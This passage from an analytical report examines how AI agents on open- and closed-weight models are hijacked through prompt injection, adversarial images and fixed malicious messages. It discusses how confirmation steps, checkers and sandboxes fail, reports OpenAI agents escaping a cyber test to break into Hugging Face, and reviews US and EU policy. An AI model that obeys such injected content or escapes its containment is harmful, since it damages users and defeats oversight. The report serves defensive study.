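- Computing a gradient takes about as much work as running the model a few times with the weights, but about 150,000 queries without them, so λ is around 50,000.

At the high end of this range, outside testers can't catch up the way Anderson expected them to. If λ is 100, 10,000 outsiders need only ten hours each to match 1,000 hours of testing by a closed developer's staff. If λ is 50,000, they need 5,000 hours each, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A closed developer that attacks its own model with gradients could therefore stay ahead of outsiders for a long time, if it can also fix what it finds. But attackers would avoid this route and use a surrogate or a written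 instruction instead.

### What carries over to code and to weights

Anderson's result is a reasonable starting point for agent code. OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories are enough for statistical analysis, and a developer can usually fix a mistake without changing the rest of the program. However, the flaws aren't independent. The same mistake recurred in OpenClaw's chat adapters, and such patterns could help attackers or defenders.

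OpenClaw also does not meet the condition that fixes take effect immediately, because many owners update late. A program that keeps growing may never become much safer, whether its code is public or private. Anderson expected new code to cause most of a program's failures, so a project that adds features quickly can introduce flaws as fast as reviewers remove them.

Hiding the code of an agent that people install probably adds little lasting security, since attackers can get a copy and λ is likely to be small. Keeping the code on a provider's servers adds more, because the provider's staff can read it and attackers have no copy. This was the case in the worked example, where secrecy cut the rate to a tenth. The advantage will last longer if few outsiders would have reviewed the code anyway, which is probably true of most agents less popular than OpenClaw.

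The equivalence result doesn't carry over to weights, because finding one adversarial image still leaves others to find. When a developer publishes weights, attackers can immediately compute images that make the model write an exact command. Defenders benefit later, and only if somebody retrains the model and users switch to the new version. The old weights stay in circulation, so attackers can keep computing images that work against anyone still using them.

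Rescorla had a similar worry about ordinary software. As Anderson summarises it, disclosing and fixing a flaw may do more harm than good if flaws are independent. Fixing one barely makes the program harder to attack, because so many others remain, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix becomes an easy target. The worry seems better founded for a published adversarial image than for most flaws in code, because the supply of such images is practically endless. It is weaker for a published attack method, which defenders can use to generate as many training examples as they need.

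Kerckhoffs's rule remains useful for weights if developers use it as a standard for testing. A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still judge the model by how well it withstands an attacker who has them. If a thief copied the weights, or someone published a very similar model, the developer would at least know how much protection was left. With public weights, outsiders can run that test themselves and sometimes make the model more resistant to such an attacker, as the SecPO researchers did with Qwen3.6-27B. It is unclear how many people who run the original model have switched to their version.

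## The choices open to developers, deployers and governments

A developer can publish some parts of an agent and withhold others, share the weights with a few people, or release them later. The deployer's choices often matter more, because they limit the damage from a hijacking no matter which model the agent uses.

### Between fully open and fully closed

Google publishes the code of Gemini CLI, the command-line agent that Trail of Bits hijacked, but keeps the weights of its Gemini models private. Outsiders can find and report faults in published code, as they did hundreds of times with OpenClaw. Attackers can learn the exact format of a command from the code, but that probably helps them much less without the weights. If the model obeys text in a picture, defenders who read the code can add a filter, but only Google can retrain the model.

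A developer could also let selected auditors work with the weights. The auditors could then run the strongest attacks, and attackers would gain nothing unless somebody leaked the weights. As of January 2026, no external evaluators had tried this on a closed model, and it is unclear whether official arrangements include access to the weights. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary agreements for CAISI to evaluate major developers' models before release, mainly for risks related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

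In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order requires safeguards against leaks and insiders but doesn't specify whether access includes the weights. Evaluators would have little time to spare, because 30 days contain about 21 working days and *Expanding External Access* suggests that they need more than 20.

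A private audit helps deployers only if they learn the result. An auditor could use the weights to compute images meant to hijack the agent, then publish how often they worked while keeping the images secret.

Delaying a release gives the developer time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the weights to compute attacks. OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, then released them in August. Reflection AI later hijacked GPT-OSS-120B with one fixed message in 32.5% of cases, so the delay evidently didn't make the model resistant to a simple text attack. A delay helps against hijacking only if the developer uses it to test for and fix that weakness. It needn't be long, since retraining Qwen3.6-27B in the SecPO study took seven hours once there was a set of strong attacks to train on.

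A developer can also release weights with attack results and a more resistant version. Reflection AI published Beam's hijacking rate beside those of its rivals, even though most of them were hijacked less often. The SecPO researchers published their retrained Qwen model and its training set. Attackers can study the retrained model too, but they could already study the original, so the release probably helps defenders more.

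Such releases would be more useful for computer-use agents if they included tests with adversarial images. The developer could compute adversarial patches with the final weights and report how often they work on unfamiliar screens, as the Oxford team did. It could also make the resistant version the standard download, so that users get it even if they don't know another version exists.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

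Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, told the Web Summit in Lisbon that a business must secure the whole system it deploys. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that he considers this necessary for both open and closed models.

Deployers should expect some attacks to succeed. Suppose an agent meets hostile content in 200 tasks a year and obeys it 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hijacking is

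*1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%*

The harm an agent can do depends largely on what it can reach. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) recommends giving agents credentials with a narrow scope. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is the same as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege.

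Narrow permissions help less when the agent's job requires a dangerous permission. An agent that pays invoices must be able to make payments, and an attacker may only need it to pay the wrong account. The deployer can still reduce the possible loss with a spending limit or a list of approved recipients.

Isolation means running the agent on a separate or virtual machine that holds nothing valuable, and restricting what the machine can contact. US agencies recommended this in October 2026 for organisations that train or test powerful agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their advice includes using each machine only once and sending its traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed addresses. An agent restricted this way can't open unlisted websites, which rules out much ordinary browsing.

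Even with a strict list of allowed services, a hijacked agent may be able to send data out through an email service on the list. Running the agent on a separate machine also can't protect an online account that the agent is logged in to.

The barrier can also fail. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first escaped from a test of their cyber abilities, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. No outside attacker had hijacked them. A weaker agent might not find a way out by itself, but an attacker could show it one.

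Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint Security warns in IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* that attackers can plant malicious code in the repositories from which people download models. He recommends running code from open-weight models in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system, or using a programming interface.

A third measure is to stop the agent before a payment, deletion or other consequential action and ask the user to confirm. OpenGCUA's rule about asking the user existed only in its prompt, so a hijacked model could ignore it. Gemini CLI's connection to Zapier approved every action by default, and an attacker who stole an OpenClaw token could turn off confirmation requests. A better confirmation step would run in code that the model can't change, be on by default, and require a separate login to disable. It should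 also display the actual command, because a hijacked model could write a summary that makes a harmful command look safe.

Confirming an agent's actions takes time and attention. At ten seconds each, 40 requests a day take nearly seven minutes, and a user who has approved the first 39 may not read the last one carefully. If the agent asked only before actions that are hard to undo, users would get fewer requests and would probably take them more seriously.

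The agent code can also check each action against the user's request before carrying it out:

*allow a only if C(u, a) = yes*

Here *u* is the request, *a* is the proposed action, and *C* is the checker, which is a second model or a set of fixed rules. The checker doesn't receive the screenshot, so an attacker's image can influence it only through the action. If the user asked about the weather and the agent tries to read a private key, even a simple checker should reject the action.

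Checking actions is harder for an agent that acts by clicking at a pair of coordinates. The agent's code has to determine which button is there, and on a web page the attacker may have written the button's label. A checker that can't see the products also can't detect that the agent is buying the wrong T-shirt.

If the checker could read the page, it would have that information but would also be exposed to the same attack. This happened with MELON, whose second run also read the hostile text.

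Several measures together can still stop more attacks than one alone. If 9% of attacks get past a model's training and a checker misses 20% of those, 1.8% will succeed. This assumes the two defences fail independently, and an attacker who designs one attack to beat both will probably succeed more often.

All these measures work with both open and closed models, though a deployer may not be able to install them all. Someone who runs an open-source agent can add a checker to its code. A customer of a closed product can usually limit the accounts it uses, but may depend on the vendor to provide confirmation requests and checks.

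### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The July letter in support of open weights started with 25 companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. PPC Land reports 77 signatories by 27 July, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, counts more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed although they mostly offer closed models. OpenClaw, Cisco, depthfirst and Reflection AI also signed.

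The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that openness helps security because many teams can examine a model and repair what they find, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This is a reasonable concern for agents, since nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index ran on three model families. But the letter offers no measurements and doesn't discuss hijacked agents.

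In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei rejects a ban on open weights and accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights. His second is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they don't reliably act as their developers intend. He thinks open weights may increase the second risk, because developers can't easily add guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the model.

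Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where he fears that an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence would take years. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release.

Most of this argument is about misuse by a model's owner, which is a different danger from hijacking. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard got past Kimi 2.6's safeguards by interfering with its system instructions. Anyone who runs the model can change those instructions, but someone running an agent for honest work has no reason to use them to get past its safeguards.

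Amodei's concerns about monitoring and withdrawal are more relevant to hijacking, because attackers can practise on a downloaded model without being seen and old weights stay in use. The letter's argument about repair also applies, but only to people who switch to a repaired model such as SecPO's.

Supporters of open weights also cite Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack. The Indian Express identifies the open model Hugging Face turned to as GLM 5.2, from China. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, cites the same incident but wrongly names Claude as the attacker.

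In October, Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said he couldn't speak for open models, then said that "by definition, there's more risk with them", according to Bergen and Mackenzie's *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*. His claim is stronger than Amodei's and hard to reconcile with it, since Amodei had written that testing should determine whether open models pose more risk. The definition implies only that an attacker can get the weights. Whether this makes an agent riskier overall depends on how the developer trained the model and what the deployer lets it do.

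Gilbert replied that people can also fix the vulnerabilities they can see. This applies more to mistakes in agent code than to adversarial images.

Each side has a commercial interest in the outcome. Princen leads Anthropic's sales outside the United States, where open models are attracting customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open models broaden demand for Nvidia's chips.

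### US policy on open weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open weights for risks instead of restricting them at that stage. The Trump administration has also supported open weights. Its June 2026 order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence for releasing a model.

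The administration appears to have gone further and left open models out of its voluntary tests. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the tests would not cover open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption for open models from US companies. It also reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so it is hard to tell which account is right.

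The exemption would leave out the models that developers can't withdraw if a test comes too late. It probably matters less for hijacking, because the order's tests measure a model's ability at cyber tasks. A model could be harmless by that measure and still obey any instruction it finds on a web page.

Officials and lawmakers have focused more on where open models come from. In November 2026, two Republican House committee chairs urged the administration to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a milder proposal to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The administration had not adopted the proposal when the article was published.

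A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily someone can hijack it. In Reflection AI's test, two Chinese models resisted the malicious message every time, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B often obeyed it. A buyer worried about hijacking would learn more from a test of the particular agent than from a country-of-origin label.

### European law

The EU AI Act treats models and the systems built on them separately. A provider of a general-purpose model with an open-source licence and public weights doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires from other providers. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

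This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models, open or closed, must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The tests could include attempts to hijack an agent, but the Act doesn't mention hijacking or set a maximum success rate for attacks.

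The European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to help. This is the clearest legal basis for outside inspection, but it doesn't give researchers the right to examine a closed model on their own initiative.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come closest to addressing the attacks described here. Once these rules apply, such systems will have to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including with adversarial examples. An agent that books hotels or tidies a user's files would not normally count as high-risk, and the Act imposes few duties on open-source systems outside that category.

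### Official work on agent security

US agencies have started to write guidance on agents, but none of it binds companies. In January 2026, the government asked the public for information on how to secure them, through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). In February, NIST launched a programme to develop technical standards for agents, including their identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

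Recent documents refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, which can be confusing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to an executive order directing agencies to change the term. CAISI's name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The most detailed advice is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's controls. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. An agent that obeys a prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition, even if it does the same damage as one that goes wrong by itself.

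Parnes criticises the practices for leaving out prompt injection and controls on agents' identities. This is partly because the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents. Narrow permissions and restricted network access would also limit the harm from a hijacking. But a company that used the definition to decide which incidents to investigate or report could miss the attacks discussed here.

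NIST addressed attacks more directly in November with a draft taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). It classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals and knowledge, and describes ways to reduce the harm. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents, and invites comments until 18 December. A common vocabulary could make studies easier to compare, but it doesn't require developers to test anything.

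The table shows how these laws and documents deal with inspection and hijacking as of early December 2026.

| Law or document | Legal force | Access for inspection | Resistance to hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | The Commission can request access | Adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, with no specific test for hijacking |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding once the rules apply | Authorities can request documentation and, in some cases, source code | Required, with adversarial examples named |
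| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Government access for up to 30 days before other partners | Not mentioned |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Voluntary | Independent external auditors recommended | Hijacking outside the main definition, though some controls would help |
| NIST's draft taxonomy | Draft guidance | No right of access | Attacks and countermeasures described, with no duty to use them |

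NIST's planned update to its general security incident-response guide may fill part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A hijacked agent would probably belong in the first part, although its owner might at first think it had only malfunctioned.
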